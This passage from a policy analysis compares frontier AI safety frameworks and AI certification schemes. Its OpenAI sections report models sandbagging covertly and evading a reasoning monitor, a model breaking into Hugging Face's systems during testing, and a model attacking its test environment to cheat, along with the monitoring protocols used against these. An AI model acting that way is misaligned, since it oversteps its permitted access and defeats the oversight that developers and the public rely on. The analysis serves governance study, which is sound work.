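Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the dangers Anthropic's models pose, how well the safeguards work and why the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. If a comparison with the risks from other companies' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide.

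The reports reduce the incentive to deny danger, because Anthropic can acknowledge a serious risk without automatically having to pause. But an outside review is mandatory only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information, though the trust can also request one. Otherwise, Anthropic assesses its own risks, which Williams and Freund compare to grading its own homework.

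Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for improving safeguards. The company says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. By April 2, 2026, five weeks after version 3.0 took effect, it had met two goals: launching research projects on unusually strong security and completing an internal report on data retention. It replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects. If the goals keep getting harder, this practice could raise safeguards step by step. But goals that a company can meet in five weeks are a weak test, and a security project doesn't make the model weights safer until it produces results.

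#### A threshold that is still moving

Crossing the threshold for automated AI research still has consequences, so Anthropic still has an incentive not to declare it crossed. Version 3.4 narrowed the threshold. Suppose AI tools would double the pace of progress, but a chip shortage halves it, so progress continues at its old rate. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold on grounds of faster progress, even though progress would be half as fast without the tools. It could still count the threshold as crossed if a model could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost.

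Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to identify the start of a rapid cycle in which AI improves AI, and that progress might instead continue at a steady pace. This is a reasonable definition of the danger, but it means Anthropic could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without triggering the mandatory outside review.

### Outside review and lost trust

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, assessed part of Anthropic's July 2026 report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the safeguards or the models' training.

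Outside review would be especially useful for the risk that models carry out sabotage. Anthropic accepts that a developer's argument that this risk is low may at first rely heavily on its models' limited capabilities. That argument gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic also warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, which would make the company's own results less reliable just as they become more important.

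Anthropic also lost some trust when it dropped its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund report complaints that the company had made the commitment look more binding than it was. They understand why people might now doubt its new commitments, and they think Anthropic can rebuild trust only by following through on them.

A company can therefore damage its reputation by weakening a safety policy, and Karnofsky expects a similar fear of embarrassment to make the Roadmap work. In this case, the prospect of criticism did not prevent the change. Other developers may also learn from the criticism to promise less, since a company that never commits to a pause can't be blamed for dropping one. pnpm's no-downgrade rule creates a similar incentive.

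### Is ASL-3 a floor or a ceiling?

ASL-3 is now mainly a minimum standard. In May 2025, Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections, but it has since promised to keep them at least as strong. That promise is more specific for jailbreaks than for theft of the model weights. The classifiers must be at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic deployed, while on security the policy mentions only "a number of noteworthy security controls." Outsiders would therefore notice a weaker classifier more easily than weaker protection of the weights. Anthropic can also still revise the policy, as it did when it narrowed the protection against insiders.

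Anthropic can go beyond ASL-3 and has public goals for doing so, but the required level no longer rises with the danger. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 for a model that could substantially help a state program develop weapons. Version 3.4 calls for protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3, applied to more uses, for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Whether Anthropic does more will depend on its own goals, its competitors and outside pressure.

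## Capability thresholds at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has kept thresholds that require stricter safeguards as its models become more dangerous. In September 2026, it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated at its highest threshold. Anthropic had dropped its upper levels before declaring that any of its models needed them, so Astra is the best available example of a developer reaching the top of its own scale.

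### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy the company first published in December 2023. It covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and the Critical threshold if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat.

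| Risk area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits important flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
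| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

If a model reaches the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have tight security while developing it and strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it. For a model that reaches High only in self-improvement, OpenAI needs just the security. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. It promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified which safeguards would be sufficient, and in 2025 it had not yet specified them.

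OpenAI starts rating a model with automated tests, deciding in advance what score on each test would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and any other evidence, and can ask for deeper studies. It then makes a recommendation, company leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside testers may contribute evidence but have no vote on the rating.

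The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and points out that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind the assessments, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

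### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its Frontier Safety Framework pairs each one with a recommended security level (SL) based on RAND's scale. The 2025 editions recommend SL2 for a model that could substantially help attackers cause mass casualties or carry out serious cyberattacks, SL3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could replace whole teams of AI researchers. When a model reaches a threshold, internal Google councils review the company's response.

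Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below each critical level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards, but concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. An alert, by contrast, lets a developer easily acknowledge a growing danger, but the developer can then stay in that middle state for a long time without having to meet the next level's requirements.

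### OpenAI's record of ratings

The main sources for the 2026 ratings are OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Path to Astra* and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (all 2026).

| Date | Model | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Precaution |
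| By August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High in cybersecurity | OpenAI's assessment |
| August 7, 2026 | Astra | Possibly Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI could not rule it out |
| September 1, 2026 | Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Direct evidence |
| September 3, 2026 | Astra | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| September 3, 2026 | Astra | Below High in self-improvement | OpenAI's assessment |

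The evidence for the Critical rating is strong. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and, separately, took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

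#### What the Critical rating cost

Some of the delays that summer had a different cause. Another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.

Concern about a Critical rating led OpenAI to add further restrictions from August 7. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, encrypted copies of the model and began monitoring every use of it with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. If monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

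OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks.

OpenAI judged the new safeguards sufficient and released Astra on September 3, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

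### Did OpenAI meet its own requirements?

The first dispute concerns a High rating. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that an AI watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and possibly state law, with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the claim.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, before large-scale internal use of models rated High in cybersecurity. But the accompanying description of the danger concerns models that can also work independently for long periods, so readers could disagree about whether every High cyber model needs these safeguards or only the more autonomous ones.

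In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It announced plans to revise it on August 18, 2026, 11 days after saying that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was then under way. The Astra system card still used the 2025 thresholds. When OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* at the end of September, it was still working on a framework to codify its safeguards for training.

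OpenAI also never completely halted development of Astra, because work that met the new security requirements could continue. It can reasonably argue that those requirements were the missing Critical standard, so its promise to halt no longer applied once it had specified them. But on that reading, OpenAI wrote the standard for its highest threshold within weeks, with a model waiting for release, and then decided for itself that it had met that standard.

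The unfinished standard may also have made it easier for OpenAI to admit that Astra was Critical, because OpenAI could choose requirements it was able to meet in about a month. At Anthropic, the prospect of a long pause had put pressure on staff to rate models below the next threshold. Leaving the top tier undefined can therefore lead developers to rate their models more honestly, but it can also weaken the tier's requirements.

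### Caution in the ratings and what could hide below them

Most of OpenAI's ratings lean toward caution. Astra exceeded the warning scores on three of the four tests for High in biology. On one of the three, it exceeded the warning score of 80 percent only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised its score from 63 to 90 percent. OpenAI also thought that two of the three tests might have become too easy to be informative, but it still applied the High safeguards.

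Astra's ratings below a threshold are harder to check. OpenAI replaced two of its three old tests for Critical in biology with three new ones, and Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tests in the new set. A developer that changes its tests as models improve could make a threshold harder to reach. However, OpenAI published the results of the old tests one last time, which helps outsiders judge the change.

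The self-improvement rating also deserves an outside check. OpenAI concluded that its most capable released model helped each of its researchers less than a very good mid-career engineer would. But the company had little to gain from choosing a lower rating, because a High rating would have required only tight security, which Astra's cybersecurity rating already required.

A model could also make itself look less dangerous by deliberately doing badly on tests, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers on a test of hazardous knowledge and hide that it was doing this on purpose. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. Astra was following instructions, so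 the result is not evidence that it sandbagged on the tests behind its ratings, but it does make a low score less reassuring than it was for earlier models.

The record shows no clear case of OpenAI placing a model in a lower tier than it warranted, and several cases of caution, but OpenAI chose the tests, the evidence and the ratings. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four outside organizations began evaluating its alignment, safeguards and monitoring in November 2026. A blind second rating of the same models would test more directly whether OpenAI rates them too low.

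### Eleven followers and the race to the top

Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top," in which developers compete to be safer. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since 2023. OpenAI's 2025 framework acknowledges that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel a practice in Anthropic's policy, and that its criteria for choosing which dangers to track draw partly on Meta's framework.

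Competition was only one reason the frameworks spread. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) links many of them to promises companies made to governments at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. A company can also publish a framework without matching the strictest one. The count of 11 is good evidence that the format spread, but we can infer little from it about how much safer the companies became.

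OpenAI both expanded and cut back its commitments in 2025. It made self-improvement a separate risk area, but stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list for further research. It also dropped the labels "low" and "medium," which it said played no part in its safety work.

Fortune (2025) described another change as a loosening, because OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones with safeguards. The difference is smaller than it looks because the 2023 version of the framework measured risk after safeguards, while a High rating in the 2025 version describes what the model could do without them.

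Anthropic retreated more clearly in February 2026, when it removed its commitment to pause, and Williams and Freund feared that other companies would follow. Six months later, OpenAI still had its promise to halt development in place, and it slowed work on Astra. That is some evidence against a quick race to the bottom, though the rewritten framework will be a better test.

The two companies also disagree about which dangers a framework should cover. Anthropic had listed cyber operations only as a capability under assessment, not as a formal risk category, and it removed its references to them in the February revision. Williams and Freund suggest the removal may reflect a view that such risks are unlikely to be catastrophic. That September, OpenAI declared its first Critical model in the area of cybersecurity. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for a model like Astra to cross.

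OpenAI's largest safeguard improvements in 2026 followed a breach by one of its models and a jump in cyber ability. There is no sign that it was trying to catch up with a safer rival. If developers mostly strengthen safeguards after such events, a published framework may help them respond faster, but it does not push them to keep improving between events.

### Clauses for relaxing safeguards

As more developers have adopted safety frameworks, clauses that let them do less have spread too. Anthropic's clause on less careful competitors dates from October 2024. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework describes some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company's own adoption of them may depend on what others do. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025.

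OpenAI's clause applies if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Before lowering its own safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts to get dangerous help, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60 percent. OpenAI could argue that attackers will use the rival's model, and reduce its own protection to 70 percent. If attackers can switch easily, this reduction may add little risk. But other developers could then make the same argument, leaving attackers with several weakly protected models to choose from. Strengthening the rival's safeguards would then no longer solve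 the problem.

Williams and Freund think such clauses give a company a reason to argue that it adds little risk even when it adds a lot. The requirement to acknowledge the change publicly should discourage this. However, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's carelessness could influence an ordinary decision without a public announcement.

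OpenAI's published case for releasing Astra depends on its own safeguards, not on what rivals had done. The clause has probably mattered less so far than the attention it received suggests.

### When laws enforce a developer's own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Developers set their own thresholds and can revise the framework if they publish and explain the changes. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. In the European Union, companies can use the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the Code must write a safety framework with defined risk tiers.

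These laws increase the penalty for breaking a promise, which may lead developers to promise less. Suppose an ambitious promise earns a developer goodwill worth 1 unit, and the developer has an 80 percent chance of keeping it. If the developer loses 3 units through embarrassment when it breaks the promise, the expected loss is 0.6 units and the promise is worth making. If a fine raises that loss to 10 units, the expected loss is 2 units and the developer does better not to make the promise.

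OpenAI and Anthropic have both separated their legal obligations from their own policies. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet its legal duties. OpenAI did the same with its Frontier Governance Framework, which it names as its official framework under the California law.

| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
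|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Manage the most serious risks, including beyond what laws require | Meet baseline legal requirements |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
| Risk areas with thresholds | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, self-improvement | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control |
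| Response to excessive risk | Halt development at Critical until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards | Do not deploy the model without further safeguards |

The legal document counts much smaller disasters than the voluntary one does. It also includes the danger of humans losing control of a model, although OpenAI describes most of its tiers for that danger as exploratory. It discusses harmful manipulation but has no tiers for it yet. The promise to halt development, however, is in the voluntary document. That promise is probably harder to enforce through the California law than it was before OpenAI adopted the separate framework.

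This fits the worry that companies promise less when their promises are legally binding, but there is a more innocent explanation. The laws define catastrophe differently from OpenAI's own policy, and the company says it wants to keep developing that policy as its practices change. OpenAI also kept the stricter promise when it published the legal document. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. If the company later weakens that policy and leaves the legal framework unchanged, the worry will look much better founded.

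A modest promise that a regulator can enforce may still be worth more than an ambitious one that a company can drop. Anthropic faced criticism but no penalty when it abandoned its commitment to pause.

The EU Code also requires developers to define, for each serious risk, at least one tier that their model has not yet reached. OpenAI's legal framework has three tiers for cyberattacks, and the description of the third is almost identical to the Critical threshold that Astra met. OpenAI therefore seems to need a fourth. The requirement keeps a tier above the current model, as Anthropic's 2023 policy did, but the developer decides how demanding that tier will be.

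OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal framework based on the state laws. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the framework would codify SB 53, the RAISE Act and a bill in Illinois. If it also let developers write their own thresholds, it would give developers across the country the same incentive to make modest commitments.

### Shared risk tiers

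Caputo and colleagues propose replacing the companies' separate scales with a common one. Their paper grew out of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Developers would grade each AI system by the harm it is expected to cause, considering who might misuse it and how well its safeguards work, as well as what the model can do. They would repeat the grading from before training until after release, and each tier would have safeguards agreed in advance.

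In one illustration, an 85 percent chance of minor harm and a 1 percent chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95 percent chance of minor harm and a 5 percent chance of serious harm might not. If every company used the same thresholds, regulators could compare developers directly and add up the risk from all of them, which is impossible when one company tracks cyberattacks and another does not. Developers would also find it harder to lower their requirements unnoticed.

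Uncertain risk estimates make it hard to assign a model to a tier. For example, a developer might estimate a 2 percent yearly chance that its model will contribute to an attack that kills 1,000 people, or 20 expected deaths a year. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure lies between 2 and 200. With tier boundaries at 10 and 100 expected deaths, the model could belong in any of three tiers, and the developer could reasonably argue for the lowest. Car engineers also share a table of levels, yet small teams of experts gave the same hazard very different ratings.

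Caputo and colleagues accept that numerical estimates of some risks would have too much error to be useful. They would grade those risks by comparing a model's effects with agreed scenarios, and use capability thresholds like OpenAI's where scenarios also fail. Cybersecurity looks like the best place to start, since organizations already report attacks and minor harms should appear before major ones. For loss of control, even the size of the possible harm is hard to estimate.

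Caputo and colleagues also acknowledge that the variety of company frameworks has allowed useful experiments, and a common scale introduced too early could lock in a poor method. Governments and companies would also have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, a political question that developers currently answer for themselves. If they had to accept a scale that every developer could already meet, shared tiers would make it easier to see when developers settle for the minimum, but would not make the minimum stricter.

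## Tiered certificates and checklists for AI products

Capability thresholds apply to the few companies that build the most powerful models. Many more companies sell AI services or use AI in their work, and they can seek a level under schemes run by outside organizations. In the three schemes below, the company normally chooses which level to aim for.

| Scheme | Levels | Who checks | Main cost |
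|---|---|---|---|
| STAR for AI | Level 1 is a questionnaire; Level 2 adds outside assurance | The company at Level 1, an independent assessor at Level 2 | Staff time at Level 1, an audit at Level 2 |
| AI Security Verification Standard | 1 to 3, with increasing depth of assurance | Whoever the company or its customer appoints | Testing, since the standard is free |
| CMMI AI Maturity | Maturity levels up to 5 | A licensed appraisal firm | The appraisal and the work of preparing for it |

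### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, runs STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), a public registry of cloud services. It launched a version for AI services in October 2025. At Level 1, a company answers yes-or-no questions about whether its service has the security controls in the alliance's AI Controls Matrix.

Level 1 is closer to disclosure than to a test. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) describes the cloud version as a public declaration of a company's controls. A buyer who reads the answers can ask about a particular gap, which is harder with only a certificate. But nobody outside the company has to confirm a "yes," so the listing has a weakness similar to SLSA Level 1's, where anyone can forge the provenance.

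Level 2 requires outside assurance, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes several routes to it. A company can build on a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, or ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for managing AI. It can also use SOC 2, a type of audit report that many American customers already know. For the ISO routes, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Submission Guide* requires the auditor to submit the result, which makes it harder for a company to claim a certificate it doesn't have.

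The first version of Level 2 combined an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with a questionnaire that the company answered itself and an automated system scored. An auditor had therefore examined how the company managed AI, but not necessarily its answers about individual security controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) called this an initial version, for use while the industry learned more about AI risks and developed better assessments. The alliance now describes the additional controls on the ISO/IEC 42001 route as "implemented and assessed."

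#### A badge between the levels

The automated system, called Valid-AI-ted, also gives Level 1 companies a way to stand out without an audit. It uses AI to score the questionnaire and suggest improvements, and a company that passes gets a badge on its listing. The service is free to the Cloud Security Alliance's corporate members, according to the alliance's *Submit to the STAR Registry*. The system may catch vague or incomplete answers, but it doesn't check whether a company follows the procedures described in its questionnaire.

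The badge could lead some companies to forgo Level 2 and others to improve on a plain Level 1 listing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plain Level 1 listing is worth 1 to a company and costs nothing, the badge is worth 5 and costs 1, and Level 2 is worth 12. If there were no badge, a company whose audit would cost 10 would choose Level 2 for a net gain of 2, but with the badge available, it can gain 4 by stopping there. A second company, whose audit would cost 15, would never have sought Level 2, and the badge gives it a reason to improve its questionnaire. The alliance advertises the badge as offering "stronger differentiation" without a third-party audit.

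The alliance has also been adding labels alongside the two levels. In April 2026, it launched an annex on catastrophic risk, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026). In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that the registry would include AIUC-1, an outside certification for AI agents. Buyers can learn more about a particular danger from specialized labels. But a company can now collect several labels without reaching Level 2, and buyers may struggle to tell which was hardest to earn.

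### Who holds which STAR level

The older cloud registry should be a good place to look for companies moving from Level 1 to Level 2, since they have had years to do so. It had 1,000 entries in September 2020, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Security Trust Assurance and Risk STAR Registry Reaches Significant Milestone*. Fourteen months later, the alliance's *CSA Security Trust Assurance and Risk (STAR) Registry Reaches Notable Landmark* put the number at 1,500. The alliance's *CSA STAR for AI* gives a later total of more than 3,400 assessments.

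None of these totals is broken down by level. The last one also counts assessments rather than services, and one service can have several. The 3,400 assessments could mean 3,400 services that never went beyond a Level 1 self-assessment, or 1,700 services that each have one assessment at Level 1 and another at Level 2. The registry's growth shows that companies want to be listed, but it doesn't show how many settle for Level 1.

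Individual entries show that both outcomes occur. The alliance's pages for the web-hosting company *Mantle Hosting Limited* (2020) and the software service *risr/* (2021) list each at both levels in 2026. Another page, *STAR Registry Listing for Scytale AI* (2021), showed a Level 1 self-assessment that the company had last updated three years after joining. The first two pages don't prove that either company moved up from Level 1, because they give the date when each assessment was created or last renewed. A company that started with both levels would look the same as one that took six years to reach the second.

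For AI services, the entries are newer still:

| Company or service | Level | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Hub, from the insurance software company OneShield | 1 | November 2025 |
| Microsoft and Zendesk | 2 | November 2025 |
| Critical AI | 1 | February 2026 |
| Trustethica | 1, with the automated badge | August 2026 |

The Level 1 dates come from the alliance's pages *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025), *Listings for Critical AI* (2026) and *STAR Registry Listing for Trustethica* (2026). ThreatCluster's *Cloud Security Alliance Launches STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* identifies Microsoft and Zendesk as the first two companies at Level 2. These examples are not a representative sample. By December 2026, the three Level 1 companies had been listed for between 4 and 13 months, so any that intended to reach Level 2 could easily still be preparing for an audit.

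The early Level 2 companies show that a tiered scheme doesn't make everyone start at the lowest tier. Zendesk already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when STAR for AI opened, so it had done much of the work for Level 2. A small company without any certificate has far more to do to move from Level 1 to Level 2.

Level 1 alone also brings some reward. Breakout Learning, an education company, announced its Level 1 listing as a milestone and described itself as one of the first in its sector to complete the self-assessment. Whether such companies go further will probably depend on their customers, since Level 1 is enough if buyers accept any listing. The alliance encourages buyers to use the registry when choosing suppliers, but tells suppliers to pick the level that "best fits" their organization.

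To measure how services move up the levels, the alliance could publish the date each service first reached each level and keep the records of services that leave. Researchers would also need to check some of the questionnaires, as auditors did with Australian departments' self-assessments.

### OWASP's checklist and the choice of an entry level

OWASP's *AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* lists security requirements for AI systems, covering data, models, AI agents and the systems around them. OWASP is a nonprofit community that publishes free guidance on software security, and anyone can copy and adapt the standard. Each requirement has a level from 1 to 3 that indicates the depth of assurance.

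OWASP's *Preface* to the standard explains that each requirement is written so that someone can check it objectively by testing, inspection or audit. The standard leaves out aspirational advice and controls that serve only business goals. For example, a requirement that an AI agent cannot delete files without approval could qualify, because a tester can ask the agent to delete a file without approval, but a requirement to "take security seriously" would not.

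That makes a false claim easier to expose, but only if somebody runs the test. AISVS is a catalogue of requirements, not a certification program. A company can test its own product and announce a level, or a customer can write a level into a contract and hire a tester. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard recommends the standard to security chiefs as a practical way to verify whether companies build and operate AI systems securely. He works for LRQA, an assurance firm, so he may see more demand for verification than an ordinary software company would. No registry records how many products are at each level, and version 1.0 is too new to show whether companies move beyond Level 1.

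#### Changing what Level 1 contains

AISVS extends ideas from OWASP's standard for web applications, the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS). ASVS also has three levels, and they are cumulative, so a Level 2 application must meet the Level 1 requirements too. arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* reports that version 5.0, released in May 2025, revised the level model.

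The owner making such a revision has to decide how much to require of beginners. Suppose Level 1 has 100 requirements and the owner cuts it to the 60 most important. A company that meets those 60 and 10 others can now claim Level 1, and one that meets only 40 of the 60 may decide that the remaining 20 are worth the effort. But a company that met all 100 can drop the 40 that were cut and keep its label. If the owner moves those 40 to Level 2, that company has a reason to keep meeting them only if it can realistically reach Level 2 or a customer asks for it.

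A short first level, like Fischer and Lyon's basic eco-label, is easiest to justify where most companies do almost nothing. It is harder to justify where buyers treat Level 1 as proof that a product is secure, because the shorter list would give them less protection under the same name.

OWASP makes such changes visible. It locks each stable version of AISVS and does all further work in a new one, as it does with ASVS. The ASVS guidance also recommends citing the version number with each requirement, because the numbering can change. A claim of Level 1 should include the version number too, to avoid the kind of confusion that followed when Australia tightened its Level 2 without renaming it. The disadvantage of locked versions is that a company whose product met Level 1 of version 1.0 can keep citing that result, and doesn't have to meet the next version unless a customer demands it.

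### CMMI's AI maturity levels

The CMMI Institute has launched its AI Maturity (AIM) model. The institute's advance page, *CMMI AIM*, listed a July 2026 launch, and IT Brief reported the launch in the middle of that month. The model applies both to organizations that build AI and to those that only use it. It adds AI-related content to all 31 CMMI practice areas, according to ISACA's *CMMI Institute Launches New AI Maturity (AIM) Model*.

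AIM groups this content into eight domains, but an appraisal only has to cover data, security, and either development or services, according to ISACA's *CMMI AIM Provides Path for Responsible AI Integration*. The safety domain, which aims to reduce the severity and likelihood of harm from AI, is optional. A company could therefore earn a high AIM level without being appraised in that domain, although the required domains may cover some of the same dangers. A buyer who cares about harm to the public needs to know which domains the rating covers as well as its level.

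#### The first Level 5

Infosys, an Indian IT company with more than 325,000 employees, announced on November 25, 2026, that it was the first organization to reach AIM Level 5 (Infosys, 2026). *Infosys first to reach CMMI AI maturity level 5* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the appraisers sampled more than 1,000 projects from different locations and lines of business. A sample that broad makes the rating less likely to describe only one exceptional unit, which had been a common complaint about CMMI.

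Infosys was one of three organizations evaluated in AIM's pilot program, and Benchmarked, the firm that appraised it, had contributed to the same program. Both therefore had experience with the model that later applicants and appraisers will lack, though this doesn't mean the rating was wrong. Infosys said the appraisal confirmed statistically validated gains, including higher productivity and faster releases. Lagonsin gives no figures for these gains, and faster releases would not in themselves show that the company's AI had become safer.

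The first public success story came from the top level, about four months after the launch. That fits the older CMMI record, where nearly all recent ratings are at Levels 3 and 5, but one company is very little evidence of which levels others will reach.

#### Changes before any rating

Another pilot participant, Government Technical Services Corporation (GTSC), offers better evidence of how a maturity model can change practice. In ISACA's *Case Study How CMMI AI Maturity Shaped GTSC's AI Strategy*, the company says that before the pilot, AI was "everywhere at GTSC and nowhere at the organizational level." Teams used AI tools effectively but often in isolation, and approval was inconsistent.

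After the evaluation, GTSC appointed a chief AI officer, issued its first company-wide AI security policy, put approved AI tools under central management and added AI to its internal quality audits. It made these changes before it had an AIM rating to advertise, which suggests that an assessment can be useful just by finding gaps. GTSC advises other companies to read the findings as risk ratings rather than grades.

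The company also had a commercial reason to act, since it plans an AIM appraisal in 2027, along with one for Level 5 of the ordinary CMMI model. The account is the company's own, and the scheme's owner published it. Its most striking result, a weather project finished in about one month instead of an estimated three or four, compares work with and without AI, so it doesn't show what the new policies contributed. A later appraisal could check whether staff follow them.

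For now, AIM is optional even for organizations that already hold a CMMI rating. CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM Executive Summary* (2026) states that AIM leaves existing appraisals unchanged but is expected to become "increasingly integral" as AI spreads through the model. Ratings expire after three years, so if the institute eventually made the AI practices part of ordinary Level 3, every organization at that level would have to adopt them by its next appraisal. That would affect far more companies than a voluntary AI rating is likely to.

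### ISO/IEC 42001 and the single pass mark

ISO/IEC 42001 specifies how an organization should set up, run and continually improve a system for managing AI. It offers a single certificate with no levels, so organizations can't settle for an easy first tier. By October 2025, Anthropic, Zendesk and Sierra, a customer-service AI company, had posted their certificates in the STAR registry, so at least some companies will go through an audit without a lower level to start from.

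Their participation doesn't show that a single pass mark produces better practice than tiers. All three may have managed AI well before they applied, and even a complete count of certificates would leave out companies that found the standard too demanding.

Companies can also settle for the minimum when there is a single pass mark, since one that barely satisfies the auditor gets the same certificate as one that does far more. The standard requires continual improvement, which should discourage companies from stopping once they pass. But buyers can't tell from the certificate how much a company has improved, so the company may get little credit for going further.

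ISO/IEC 42001 has no tiers, but other schemes have partly added them. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the standard as evidence that a management system exists and adds its own controls for Level 2. OWASP presents AISVS as a way to verify security in the AI system itself. One of the alliance's registry pages, *Conversational AI* (2025), shows an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate next to a Level 1 self-assessment for cloud security. A buyer could correctly read that listing as a company at the lowest level or as one that has passed an outside audit.
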